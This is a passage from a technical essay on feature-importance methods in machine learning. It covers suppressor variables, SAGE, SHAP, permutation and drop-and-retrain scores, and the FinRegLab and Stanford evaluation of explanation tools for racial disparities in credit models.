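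Companies have taken up the method regardless. Zou told The Stanford Daily in 2021 that Genentech and Roche were already building a product on it, and *A conversation with James Zou* (Siranosian, 2022) quotes him as saying that emulations can inform the design of real trials. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a 2026 review, credits Trial Pathfinder with relaxing rules "without sacrificing patient safety". The myeloma, asthma and COPD studies are weak evidence for that safety claim, because neither team enrolled patients under the relaxed rules and a hazard ratio for survival or relapse doesn't count side effects. The Sanofi researchers want a separate safety analysis before anybody drops a rule. They suggest running the same method with hospital admissions or side effects as the outcome, but warn that doctors record side effects differently in ordinary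 care than in a trial.

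## What a model loses without a feature

An engineer can retrain a model without one column and compare it with the original to measure how much worse it performs. The comparison doesn't show whether the column is related to the target, or how the model already in service would perform if the column filled with errors. Researchers use the name "feature importance" for all three.

### Four questions about one feature

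Suppose a hospital's model predicts a disease from several measurements, including the patient's age. The hospital could ask four questions about age:

- Association: does knowing a patient's age, and nothing else, help to predict the disease?
- Added information: does age help somebody who already knows all the other measurements and makes the best possible use of them?
- Reliance: do the predictions of this trained model get worse if the age column turns to noise?
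- Retraining: does the same training procedure produce a less accurate model without the age column?

Association and added information are properties of the data, and reliance is a property of one trained model. How much a model loses when it is retrained without a feature depends on both the data and the training procedure.

Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, show that a feature can be associated with the target without adding information to the other features, and the reverse. If a column is associated with the target, a copy of it is too, but the copy adds nothing to the original. For the reverse, suppose the target is 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the target, but the two together determine it.

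The coin example also shows that the information a feature adds can differ from the performance a model loses when it is retrained without that feature. Given one coin, the other provides all the information about the target, but a linear model without an interaction term can't use either coin. An engineer who retrains such a model without one coin will therefore see no drop in performance.

### A feature that cancels noise

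Haufe and colleagues illustrate suppressor variables with age and blood pressure. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A model given the patient's age can adjust the blood pressure reading for it and predict the disease better, although age alone doesn't predict the disease.

Their numerical example has the same structure. The target $Y$ is 1 or −1 with equal chance, and the two features are

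$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are normally distributed noise with average zero. $X_1$ plays the part of blood pressure and $X_2$ the part of age. $X_2$ is independent of the target, but its noise is correlated with the noise in $X_1$. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use this example with variances $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and a correlation of $c = 0.8$.

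The best model uses $X_2$ to estimate the noise in $X_1$ and subtracts the estimate. When $X_2$ rises by 1, the noise in $X_1$ rises on average by

$$\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.894}{0.707} \approx 1.012$$

The best linear rule therefore computes $X_1 - 1.012\,X_2$ and uses the sign of the result as its prediction. Wilming and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which gives 0.70 for $X_1$ and −0.71 for $X_2$. The weight on $X_2$ is slightly larger in magnitude, although $X_2$ has no relation to the target.

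After the subtraction, what remains is $Y$ plus leftover noise with variance $s_1^2(1-c^2) = 0.288$. The prediction is wrong only if this noise exceeds 1 in the direction opposite to $Y$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracies with and without $X_2$ are

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.288}}\right) \approx 96.9\%, \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.8}}\right) \approx 86.8\%$$

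Shuffling $X_2$ while keeping the trained model lowers accuracy to a third figure, 80.9%. The model now subtracts the noise of a different case, which adds $1.012^2 \times 0.5 = 0.512$ to the variance of 0.8 instead of reducing it. The table lists the answers to the four questions in percentage points of accuracy.

| Question | Comparison | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Best rule from this feature alone, against guessing | 36.8 | 0 |
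| Added information | Best rule from both features, against the best rule from the other one | 46.9 | 10.1 |
| Reliance | The trained model before and after shuffling the feature | 46.9 | 16.0 |
| Retraining | The trained model, against a new one without the feature | 46.9 | 10.1 |

A high score for $X_2$ is wrong if the question is about association, but right if it is about retraining. The two 10.1s agree because this training procedure finds the best rule in both cases. The 16.0 is larger because shuffling the column does more damage than removing it. If a database fault scrambled patients' ages next week, the loss would be 16 points, compared with 10 if the hospital stopped recording age and had time to retrain the model.

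### Scores for the suppressor

Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that many methods give $X_2$. The score is non-zero for the gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance, both versions of SHAP, and counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change that flips a decision. Since the two weights are almost equal in size, that change alters $X_1$ and $X_2$ by almost the same amount. For a patient who asked how to get a different prediction, the counterfactual explanation would include a change in age, which the patient can't make.

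Looking only at the highest scores doesn't help, because the suppressor can have the highest score. In the linear rule, the suppressor's weight relative to $X_1$ is $c\,s_1/s_2$, which depends on the units. Recording age in decades instead of years makes the weight ten times as large without changing any predictions.

Some methods do return zero. One computes the covariance between each feature and the model's output. Another plots the average output among cases with the same value of $X_2$. In the example this plot is flat because the model has removed exactly the part of $X_1$ that varies with $X_2$, so the average output is the same for patients of every age.

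Conditional SHAP also uses the correlation between the features, but it gives age a nonzero attribution because it averages over both orders of revealing the features. Revealing a patient's age first leaves the expected output unchanged, while revealing it after the blood pressure changes the output, because age determines how to interpret the blood pressure. Age's attribution is half of that change.

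### Whether the score is a mistake

Haufe and colleagues regard a non-zero score for a suppressor as an error. They propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, for several reasons. Doctors and scientists tend to read a high score as evidence of such an association, so a doctor who sees age highlighted may take it for a risk factor. The model's output is also independent of age, so it is unclear in what sense the model "uses" age at all. And nobody can change a patient's age while keeping their blood pressure the same, so measuring the effect of changing age alone requires records that could never occur.

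The opposing view is that the score correctly describes the model. Janzing and colleagues' causal argument for marginal SHAP supports this view, since changing $X_2$ changes this model's output. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) reach a similar conclusion by starting from the data in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*. They propose one minimal rule, that a feature's importance should be zero if and only if the feature adds no information about the target once the others are known. In the example, $X_2$ adds 10.1 points of accuracy, so its score must be non-zero under this rule but zero under Haufe and colleagues' requirement, and no method can satisfy both.

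The opposing view seems right about the score itself. An age field can contain a typing error while the blood pressure is correct, so records with only the age changed do occur, and the model's predictions for those patients will be wrong. A hospital that believed age was unimportant and deleted it would misclassify about 13% of patients instead of 3%. As Haufe and colleagues object, tests that delete a feature and measure the damage give higher scores to methods that highlight suppressors, but deleting a suppressor does make the model less accurate.

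But Haufe and colleagues are right that people misread the scores. A score for $X_2$ doesn't show whether the feature carries information about the target or only about the noise in another feature. A biologist who followed up the top-scoring gene could spend years studying one that only affects how well the laboratory measures another gene.

Training a model on $X_2$ alone removes most of the confusion, because the model predicts no better than chance. A feature that is useless alone but improves predictions when combined with others is either a suppressor or part of an interaction, like the two coins. However, Wilming and colleagues don't expect suppressors in real data to be perfectly unrelated to the target, and they say it is unclear what the correct score would then be.

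### Five features with known roles

Ewald and colleagues tested a range of global methods on artificial data in which they knew every relationship. $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_5$ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$ with a tiny amount of noise (a standard deviation of 0.001), and $X_4$ is a copy of $X_3$ with more noise (0.1). The target is

$$Y = X_4 + X_5 + X_4 X_5 + \varepsilon$$

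where $\varepsilon$ is noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. $X_1$ and $X_2$ have nothing to do with the target. $X_3$ is associated with it only through its copy $X_4$, and adds nothing once $X_4$ is known.

They trained two models on 7,000 cases and computed the scores on another 3,000. One was a linear model with all pairwise interactions, and the other was a random forest (an average of many decision trees). Both were very accurate, with a squared error of 0.0103 for the linear model and 0.0189 for the forest.

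Conditional permutation replaces a feature's value with one drawn from cases in which the other features are similar, so the altered records stay realistic. SAGE's value function can also score a single set of features without Shapley averaging. Subtracting the value of all features but one from the value of all features measures what the omitted feature adds to the others.

| Method | Features it picked out |
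|---|---|
| One-feature model | $X_3$, $X_4$, $X_5$ |
| Conditional SAGE value of the feature alone | $X_3$, $X_4$, $X_5$ |
| Conditional SAGE, averaged over all orders | $X_3$, $X_4$, $X_5$ |
| Conditional permutation | $X_5$ |
| Drop-and-retrain | $X_5$ |
| Conditional SAGE value that the feature adds to all others | $X_5$ |
| Permutation, random forest | $X_4$, $X_5$ |
| Permutation, linear model | $X_1$, $X_2$, $X_4$, $X_5$ |
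| Marginal SAGE, random forest | Much like conditional SAGE |
| Marginal SAGE, linear model | Unclear, with mostly negative scores |

The one-feature models and the conditional SAGE value of each feature alone both gave correct results for the question about association. Averaged conditional SAGE found the same features for a slightly different reason. For a model that predicts as well as possible, a non-zero score means the feature adds information to at least one set of the other features, possibly the empty set.

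Ewald and colleagues also count the three methods that picked out only $X_5$ as correct, on the grounds that no other feature adds information once the rest are known. But by their own equation, $X_4$ does. Without it, a model has to use $X_3$ instead, and the noise between the two raises the lowest possible squared error from 0.01 to 0.03. Losing $X_5$ raises the error by about 2.01, a hundred times the increase of 0.02 from losing $X_4$. The researchers scaled each method's scores to its highest one, so $X_4$ would appear as a bar of 1%, and an engineer who deleted it on that evidence would triple the model's error.

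Permutation importance gave the two irrelevant features a nonzero score in the linear model because training had left the model with the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. Since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are almost identical, this term is almost zero for every real record. Shuffling $X_1$ stops the two halves from cancelling and raises the squared error by about $2 \times 0.36^2 \approx 0.26$, or 25 times the model's original error. The score correctly reflects the model's reliance on the two features, since a fault in either column would raise the error by that much, but it would be a mistake to read it as evidence that they are associated with the target.

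The term comes from sampling noise. The difference between $X_1$ and $X_2$ varies so little that even 7,000 cases give only a rough estimate of its coefficient, with a standard error of about $0.1/(0.001\sqrt{7000}) \approx 1.2$. A value of 0.36 is well within one standard error of zero.

Ewald and colleagues point out that an ordinary statistical test of the feature against the target is enough to answer the question about association. Methods like marginal SAGE are needlessly complicated and computationally intensive for this purpose.

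A feature can also score zero and still be associated with the target. If it affects only the target's spread, not its average, the best model under squared error ignores it, and methods that disturb the model's inputs give it a score of zero. A bank using these methods would miss an employment type that makes income less predictable without changing its average.

### What marginal SAGE measures

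Permutation importance and marginal SAGE fill in missing values without regard to the other features. Ewald and colleagues concluded that permutation importance relates to association and isn't suitable for finding out what a feature adds to the others. They took a similar view of the marginal SAGE value of a single feature, but left open what the averaged version means.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues disagree. If a feature adds nothing once the others are known, the best possible model learns not to use it. Replacing its values by any method then changes no predictions, so its score is zero. Permutation importance and marginal SAGE therefore concern the information a feature adds to the others, and conditional SAGE does not, despite the names of the two SAGE variants.

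In one example, two features have a correlation of 0.6 and the target depends on only one of them. Conditional SAGE gives the other feature a score too. If the target has no noise, the irrelevant feature explains $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the variance when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, so it gets the average, 18% of the credit.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues also ran the methods on ten correlated features, five of which contributed to the target. With 5,000 cases and gradient boosting (trees trained one after another to correct earlier errors), only three methods gave an irrelevant feature a non-zero score: conditional SAGE, conditional SAGE's value for a single feature, and the one-feature model. On records of daily bicycle rentals, which Ewald and colleagues had also used, permutation importance gave the year a score of zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues take this as evidence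 against the claim that permutation can reward features unrelated to the target. But the claim is only that this can happen, so one zero score doesn't refute it, and it did happen in the linear model with the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$.

The two results are compatible because the argument concerns the best possible model, and the linear model fell slightly short of it. More data would shrink the accidental term, but reducing its typical size to 0.01 would take about 100 million cases. The filter works well at a correlation of 0.6 but can fail badly for near-copies.

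For marginal SAGE, the argument holds in only one direction. Reyero Lobo and colleagues state that its score is zero if and only if the feature adds no information. The suppressor is a counterexample. To satisfy their conditions, let the target be a severity score with a normal distribution and variance 1 instead of a yes/no label, and leave the rest of the blood-pressure example unchanged. The best model is then $0.776\,(x_1 - 1.012\,x_2)$. Marginal SAGE evaluates it as follows:

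| Features that count as known | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 |
| $X_1$ | $0.776\,x_1$ | 0.53 |
| $X_2$ | $-0.786\,x_2$ | 1.31 |
| Both | $0.776\,x_1 - 0.786\,x_2$ | 0.22 |

Adding $X_2$ first raises the error by 0.31, because the model subtracts a correction without the value it is meant to correct. Adding it after $X_1$ lowers the error by 0.31. These two changes average to exactly zero, although retraining the model without $X_2$ would raise its error from 0.22 to 0.44.

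This result follows from a general formula. For a linear model with the lowest possible squared error, a feature's marginal SAGE score equals its weight times its covariance with the target. The score is therefore zero for a redundant feature, whose weight is zero, and for a suppressor, whose covariance is zero. Wilming and colleagues found that a Shapley division of explained variance based on the same product also assigns zero to their suppressor. If a model is close to the best possible, a non-zero marginal SAGE score is good evidence that a feature adds information, but a score of zero doesn't justify deleting the feature. Under squared error, permutation importance gives a positive score to every feature the best model uses, including suppressors, because shuffling any of them makes the model's predictions worse.

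### Averages of absolute SHAP values

Many analysts rank features without computing a loss. They average the absolute SHAP scores for each feature across all predictions and rank the features by the result, as in the study of student records. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software package of the same name, distinguishes these averages from permutation importance and SAGE because the averages measure changes in the prediction, not in the loss.

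For example, suppose two independent features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability. The target is $X_1$, but a badly trained model returns $x_1 + x_2$.

| Measure | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute SHAP value | 1 | 1 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling | 2 | 0 |
| Rise in squared error after retraining without the feature | 1 | −1 |

The average SHAP values are equal because both features move the output equally far, but $X_2$ moves it in a random direction. The model's squared error is 1, and a model correctly trained on $X_1$ alone has an error of 0, so deleting $X_2$ removes the whole error. Replacing all the true outcomes in the test data with random numbers would not change the SHAP ranking.

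Average absolute SHAP values can mislead for a good model too. In the original suppressor example, where the target is 1 or −1, the average for $X_2$ is about half that for $X_1$ (0.40 against 0.79), but retraining without $X_2$ loses about a fifth as much accuracy as retraining without $X_1$.

The averages measure how far each feature typically moves this model's output, which is useful for understanding why its scores are so spread out. An analyst who wants Shapley values on the scale of the error can use SAGE, or average the loss attributions that revealed the swapped operating rooms.

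### Noise in retraining

Drop-and-retrain importance is the most direct way to answer the retraining question, but a single comparison can mislead. Two neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights differ in accuracy, so some of the difference between the full model and the reduced one is due to the starting weights.

Suppose removing a feature lowers a model's accuracy by half a percentage point on average, and accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of half a point, with or without the feature. The difference between one run with the feature and one run without it then has a standard deviation of about 0.71 points, and the run without the feature scores higher about 24% of the time. Averaging ten runs of each model reduces this to about 1%.

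Retraining with new random weights still uses only one set of training data. Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model from its importance to a learner, meaning a training algorithm that receives a fresh sample each time. To measure importance to the learner, an engineer splits the data repeatedly and trains a model on each split. An ordinary significance test would understate the uncertainty because the training sets overlap, so their package includes a corrected test. They cite a recommendation of 25 splits, each with 90% of the data for training, and the package warns users who run fewer than ten.

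For 100 features and 25 splits, drop-and-retrain requires training 2,525 models, compared with 25 for permutation importance. Testing so many features also produces false alarms, as in the hospital's monitoring plots, so Burk and colleagues advise correcting for the number of tests.

Conditional permutation can estimate the same loss without retraining. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that, for squared error and the best possible model, its score is exactly twice the drop-and-retrain score. Suppose the model's output has variance $V$ among cases with the same values of the other features. A model without the feature can only predict the average of these outputs, which raises the expected squared error by $V$. Conditional permutation replaces each output with another drawn at random from the same group, which raises the error by $2V$ because that is the average squared difference between two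 random draws. In their experiments with the bicycle data, the retrained scores varied more than the conditional-permutation scores.

To get this saving, the analyst must model how each feature depends on the others. Burk and colleagues offer several ways to do this. Assuming normal distributions is fast but works only for numerical features. A method based on random forests also handles categorical features but takes more computation.

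### Scoring one ensemble

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, traced where the error in a drop-and-retrain score comes from. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the excess error of the full model, the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best possible model, and let $\mathcal{E}_{-i}$ be the same for the model without feature $i$. Then

$$\text{estimated score} - \text{true score} = \mathcal{E}_{-i} - \mathcal{E} + \text{sampling error}$$

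The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. The excess error of a flexible model often shrinks more slowly, so it eventually becomes the larger of the two. If training is harder with the feature than without it, the full model has the larger excess error and the score is too low, and can even be negative for a useful feature.

Averaging the scores of many separately trained models doesn't cure this, because each score contains the same typical excess error. Paillard and colleagues recommend averaging the models' predictions instead and then computing one score for the combined model, or ensemble. The ensemble predicts better, so there is less excess error to distort the score. They calculate that with $B$ models whose outputs have a correlation of $\rho$, the distortion shrinks by the factor

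$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}$$

Averaging ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the error variance to 55% of a single model's. This calculation covers only errors that differ between the models, and averaging does not remove errors that all of them share.

In experiments on three artificial functions, with 20 features and 512 cases, the ensemble's scores were closer to the true scores than the averaged scores were, and they better separated relevant features from irrelevant ones. The advantage also appeared for SAGE, whose error has a similar formula. It was negligible for conditional permutation, which runs the same model twice, so most of the excess error cancels. An ensemble's score is a more accurate answer to the questions about added information and retraining, but it isn't the right measure of reliance for a hospital that uses a single model.

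Paillard and colleagues also applied the method to 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a health study, to find blood proteins that help to predict body mass index. An ensemble of ten models explained 62% of the variance, against 54% for the average single model. Both approaches gave high scores to proteins with a known link to obesity, such as the hormone leptin. Only the ensemble gave IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2 scores clearly different from zero. Biologists already associate these two proteins with insulin and body fat, which makes the result plausible, though nobody knows the true scores in these data.

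The researchers started with 2,922 proteins and, before training any model, kept the 50 with the strongest individual linear association with body mass index. This step measures association, and the retraining that follows measures added information. A protein that corrects the measurement of another, as age corrects blood pressure, would have little or no association with body mass index on its own. The first step would have discarded it, so no later score could show what the model lost without it.

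## Bias in lending models

Retraining a model without a feature shows how much accuracy the model loses. A lender may also want to remove a feature because it contributes to racial disparities in lending decisions. In the largest public test of explanation tools on credit models, some tools identified such features, but retraining without them usually made the models less accurate without making their decisions much more equal.

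### Four questions about bias

The question "is the model biased?" can mean four different things:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the model respond to a protected attribute? | Change the attribute alone and compare the outputs |
| Do outcomes differ between groups? | Compute a fairness metric, such as the ratio of approval rates |
| Which inputs carry the difference? | Divide the gap between the groups among the inputs |
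| Are the labels themselves unfair? | Look for evidence outside the model, such as the prices that borrowers paid in the past |

A model without a race column may still use a proxy, a feature that stands in for race because the two are correlated.

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) explains that US law has separate doctrines for the first two questions. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a characteristic such as race, and the doctrine generally keeps such characteristics out of credit models. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group disproportionately. A lender can defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, but loses if an alternative would reasonably meet that need with less harm. As of July 2023, the Supreme Court had confirmed the disparate-impact doctrine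 for housing but had not ruled on whether it applies under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers credit in general.

Fairness metrics can give different results for the same model. Suppose everyone in group A has a credit score of 5, while half of group B scores 3 and the other half scores 7. The average score is 5 in both groups, but a lender that approves everyone above 4 approves all of group A and only half of group B.

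### Dividing a gap between two groups

Attribution gives a direct answer to one version of the third question. By completeness, an applicant's attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction $b$:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i \phi_i(x)$$

Averaging this over each group and subtracting one average from the other gives

$$E_A[f] - E_B[f] = \sum_i \bigl(E_A[\phi_i] - E_B[\phi_i]\bigr)$$

The baseline prediction cancels because it is the same for both groups. The gap in mean score therefore equals the sum of the gaps in mean attribution.

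For example, a lender computes a credit score as 2 × income + tenure, where income is in tens of thousands of euros and tenure is the number of years in the current job. The mean income is 3 in group A and 2 in group B, and mean tenure is the same in both. The groups are equally large, so the average income is 2.5. With the average applicant as the baseline, the attributions are:

| Feature | Mean attribution, group A | Mean attribution, group B | Gap |
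|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 × (3 − 2.5) = 1 | 2 × (2 − 2.5) = −1 | 2 |
| Tenure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The whole gap of 2 comes from income, although group membership is not an input. For a linear model, the lender could find this more easily by multiplying each coefficient by the difference in group means. Attribution extends the calculation to models without coefficients.

Both groups need the same baseline. If an analyst compares each applicant with the average of the applicant's own group, each feature's mean attribution is zero in both groups. The explanation then doesn't show that group B scores 2 points lower.

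In a linear model, any shared baseline divides the gap among the features in the same way. When features interact, the choice of baseline can change the division, as it changed the scores for $f = x_1 x_2$ in the first section.

The attribution also depends on the value function. Suppose the lender adds a column for group membership to the income example, and the model ignores it. Marginal SHAP attributes none of the gap to the column. If tenure is unrelated to both income and group, conditional SHAP attributes 1 of the 2 points to it, because knowing an applicant's group helps to predict their income. Marginal SHAP is the better choice for finding which inputs the model itself uses to produce a gap.

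The equation covers mean scores, but a lender may care more about approvals. An analyst can apply the same equation to the decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, to split the difference in approval rates among the features. The equation doesn't split a ratio of approval rates, because a ratio isn't a difference between averages.

*Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) applies Shapley's rule to fairness metrics. In such a calculation, the value function $v(S)$ is the metric when only the features in $S$ are treated as known. When no features are known, all applicants get the same score, so if that score is high enough for approval, the ratio of approval rates is 1. The features' shares then add up to the model's actual ratio minus 1. For a gap in mean score between two groups, this calculation gives the same answer as subtracting one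 group's mean SHAP values from the other's.

None of these calculations can show whether the gap is justified. Even if income predicts repayment well, the lender would still have to show that it needs to use income and that no less harmful alternative would work.

### Zero and high scores for a protected attribute

In the income example, marginal SHAP gives the unused group column an attribution of zero for every applicant, even though group B scores 2 points lower. The zero correctly shows that the model doesn't respond to the column, but it doesn't show that outcomes are equal.

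A model can respond directly to a feature whose mean attribution is zero. Suppose a model adds 1 point for married applicants with long tenure and subtracts 1 point for married applicants with short tenure, and the two groups are equally common. Marital status then has a mean attribution of zero, although changing it alone would change every applicant's score. An engineer can also deliberately build a model whose explanations hide its reliance on a protected attribute.

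A high score doesn't prove discrimination either. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may use a protected attribute only to remove irrelevant variation from another feature, as it would with a suppressor variable. Suppose the recorded income of group A includes a temporary allowance of 1 that will end before repayment starts, and the two groups are otherwise equally well off. A lender could correct for the allowance with this model:

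$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{recorded income} - 2 \times \text{group A} + \text{tenure}$$

where "group A" is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. Recorded income contributes 2 points to the gap in favour of group A, and group membership contributes −2. The total gap is zero. Deleting the group column because of its high score would give group A an undeserved lead of 2 points.

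The high score correctly shows that the model responds to group membership, and it would be misleading only if taken as evidence of unequal outcomes. The lender might still have a legal problem, because the model uses a protected characteristic.

### The FinRegLab and Stanford evaluation

In real credit data, nobody knows which features are behind a gap. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford's business school therefore compared the tools' answers with features chosen at random. Seven companies that sell explanation tools took part, and the researchers added their own versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. They published the companies' results anonymously.

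The data came from a national credit bureau and covered just over 600,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted whether an applicant would default on any credit card within two years. Blattner and colleagues compared Black and Hispanic applicants, whom they call the minority group, with non-Hispanic white applicants. The data didn't record race, so the researchers inferred it from surnames and locations, which must have put some applicants in the wrong group.

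They trained four models of their own. The adverse impact ratio is the minority group's approval rate divided by the white group's, so 1 means equal rates. The standardised gap is the difference in mean predicted risk divided by the standard deviation of the predictions, so 0 means equal averages.

| Model | Features | AUC | Adverse impact ratio | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
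| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 652 | 0.871 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Large neural network | 652 | 0.860 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

Lenders often use 0.8 as the lowest acceptable approval ratio, and Blattner and colleagues describe 0.2 as an acceptable standardised gap. Most of these models fail the first standard and all fail the second. The researchers expect models in use to have smaller gaps, because lenders would normally revise a model several times to reduce them. The larger models were more accurate than the smaller ones and had higher approval ratios, so a simpler model isn't necessarily fairer.

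Comparing similar applicants gives a first indication of where the gap in predicted risk comes from. The researchers split applicants into 32 groups at the medians of the five features with the highest SHAP importance. For XGBoost, the average predicted risk differed by 12 percentage points between minority and white applicants overall, but by only 2 points within these groups. Most of the gap is therefore associated with differences in these five features or in others correlated with them. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is associated with each feature.

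### Which tools found the drivers

Each tool had to name the ten features that contributed most to the disparity, which the researchers call its drivers. The 11 submissions fell into three groups:

- Six combined SHAP scores with information about race. Two of them subtracted one group's mean SHAP value from the other's, as in the equation above.
- Two combined LIME or permutation importance with each feature's correlation with race.
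- Three used no importance scores. One looked for the features that best predicted race, and the other two removed or replaced a feature's extreme values and measured how the disparity changed.

The two tools that subtracted mean SHAP values ranked features by the size of the difference, regardless of its sign. A feature that narrows the gap could therefore appear in their lists as a driver of it.

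In the first test, the researchers reweighted the applicants so that a named feature had the same distribution in both groups. For example, if bankruptcies were more common among minority applicants, they gave more weight to white applicants with bankruptcies. They then measured how much the adverse impact ratio rose and repeated the test with randomly chosen features.

| Type of tool | Share of tests in which one driver beat a random feature | Average rise in the ratio from one driver |
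|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 98% | 0.17 |
| LIME or permutation importance | 88% | 0.17 |
| No importance scores | 19% | 0.06 |

When the researchers equalised three drivers at once, the LIME and permutation tools beat random features in 94% of tests and the SHAP tools in 83%. One SHAP tool did so in only 25%. A lender therefore doesn't need SHAP for this task, since ranking features by correlation with race and picking those with high permutation importance worked about as well.

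However, reweighting doesn't show that the model uses the named feature. Suppose the lender in the income example also records grocery spending, which rises exactly in line with income, and the model ignores it. Giving both groups the same distribution of grocery spending would also give them the same distribution of income, so the gap would vanish and grocery spending would pass the test as a driver. Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that the test also changes correlated features, and say that a driver should be understood as a change in the mix of applicants, not in one input.

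The second test comes closer to showing what the model uses. It changed all ten named features in the direction that should help minority applicants and left the others unchanged. The table shows averages over all tools, counting applicants as approved if their predicted risk was below 10%.

| Model | Standardised gap before and after | Adverse impact ratio before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.57 → 0.05 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
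| Small neural network | 0.57 → 0.18 | 0.60 → 0.91 |
| XGBoost | 0.57 → 0.51 | 0.63 → 0.51 |
| Large neural network | 0.56 → 0.48 | 0.67 → 0.60 |

In the two large models, the changes reduced the standardised gap a little but made the approval ratio worse. Only 4% of the submissions for XGBoost improved its ratio. One possible reason is that in such models, raising a feature can help some applicants and hurt others, so no single direction is right for everyone. Even for the small neural network, changing ten random features reduced the standardised gap to 0.04, further than changing the named features did.

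Blattner and colleagues conclude that some tools reliably identify drivers of disparities. The reweighting results support this if "driver" means a feature associated with the disparity. For the large models, there is only weak evidence that changing the features the tools identify would close the disparity.

The tools often identified different features. On the large models, the most successful tools shared an average of 5.7 of their ten drivers, while the SHAP tools as a group shared only 2.1. Some of the disagreement was minor, because two tools might identify different measures of the same kind of debt. When the researchers counted features with similar descriptions as the same, the average for the most successful tools rose to 6.8.

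### Whether acting on the drivers reduced the gap

The researchers then asked the companies for fairer alternatives to the models. Two companies proposed dropping the features most related to the disparity and retraining. For XGBoost, the better of their two alternatives reduced the disparity but made the model much less accurate, and in the worst results, accuracy fell without any reduction in the disparity.

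The income example suggests why. Suppose the lender also knows each applicant's credit-card limit, which equals income plus noise with one-ninth of income's variance. A linear model retrained without income gives the card limit a coefficient of 1.8, compared with 2 for income in the original model. The group gap shrinks by only a tenth, from 2 to 1.8, and the model loses some accuracy. The XGBoost model had 652 features, so it had many ways to recover the information in a few missing ones.

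Dropping features sometimes appeared to work better for logistic regression. Blattner and colleagues caution that this is partly because their test replaced the dropped features with others instead of just leaving them out. One company's own model also improved on the adverse impact ratio after some features were dropped, but not on the standardised gap.

Three other methods searched for a fairer model automatically. The researchers' own method adds the disparity to the quantity that training minimises, roughly as

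$$\min_f\; E\bigl[\ell(f(X), Y)\bigr] + \lambda\,\bigl|\text{standardised gap of } f\bigr|$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on fairness. Training with several values of $\lambda$ gives a range of models, so the lender can choose a balance between accuracy and equality. A second method combines this approach with adversarial debiasing, in which training penalises the model if another model can infer an applicant's group from its predictions. The third tries many combinations of features and training settings without using race, and the lender compares the results.

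All three found better alternatives to XGBoost. If the lender approves everyone with a predicted risk below 20%, the original models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.72. The fairest alternatives from the three methods had these approval rates:

| Method | Minority applicants | White applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 56% | 78% | 0.72 |
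| Alternative 1 | 66% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Alternative 2 | 67% | 78% | 0.86 |
| Alternative 3 | 76% | 86% | 0.88 |

Typically, the automated methods raised the ratio by about 0.10 and lowered the AUC by about 0.025. The fairer models also approved more people who went on to default, but exactly how many more is unclear because the reported error rates can't all be right. For example, the share of white applicants wrongly refused is reported to start at 10% and fall by 24 percentage points.

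The improvements also held on a second dataset, in which 28% of applicants belonged to the minority group instead of 20%. Two of the automated methods worked without data on the applicants' race in the new dataset, but their AUC fell by another 0.01 to 0.02 for the same fairness. This matters because some lenders fear that using race to correct a model could itself count as disparate treatment.

The automated methods didn't need a list of drivers. Attribution can still help a lender decide which features to review, for example to check whether a feature has an understandable connection with repayment. But a list of drivers describes the current model, so the lender has to train an alternative model to find out whether it would be fairer.

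### Subgroups with unusual feature importance

Comparing two broad groups can miss a problem that affects only people with a combination of characteristics, such as older single women. Ten yes/no characteristics define 59,049 groups if each can be present, absent or ignored. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2024) presents an algorithm that searches such groups for one in which a feature has unusual importance.

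They motivate the search with an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. If bright students in the majority study finance and bright students in a minority study mathematics, a model that selects finance students will work well overall but overlook the best minority students, because studying finance predicts talent only in the majority.

For feature $j$ and subgroup $g$, their measure is

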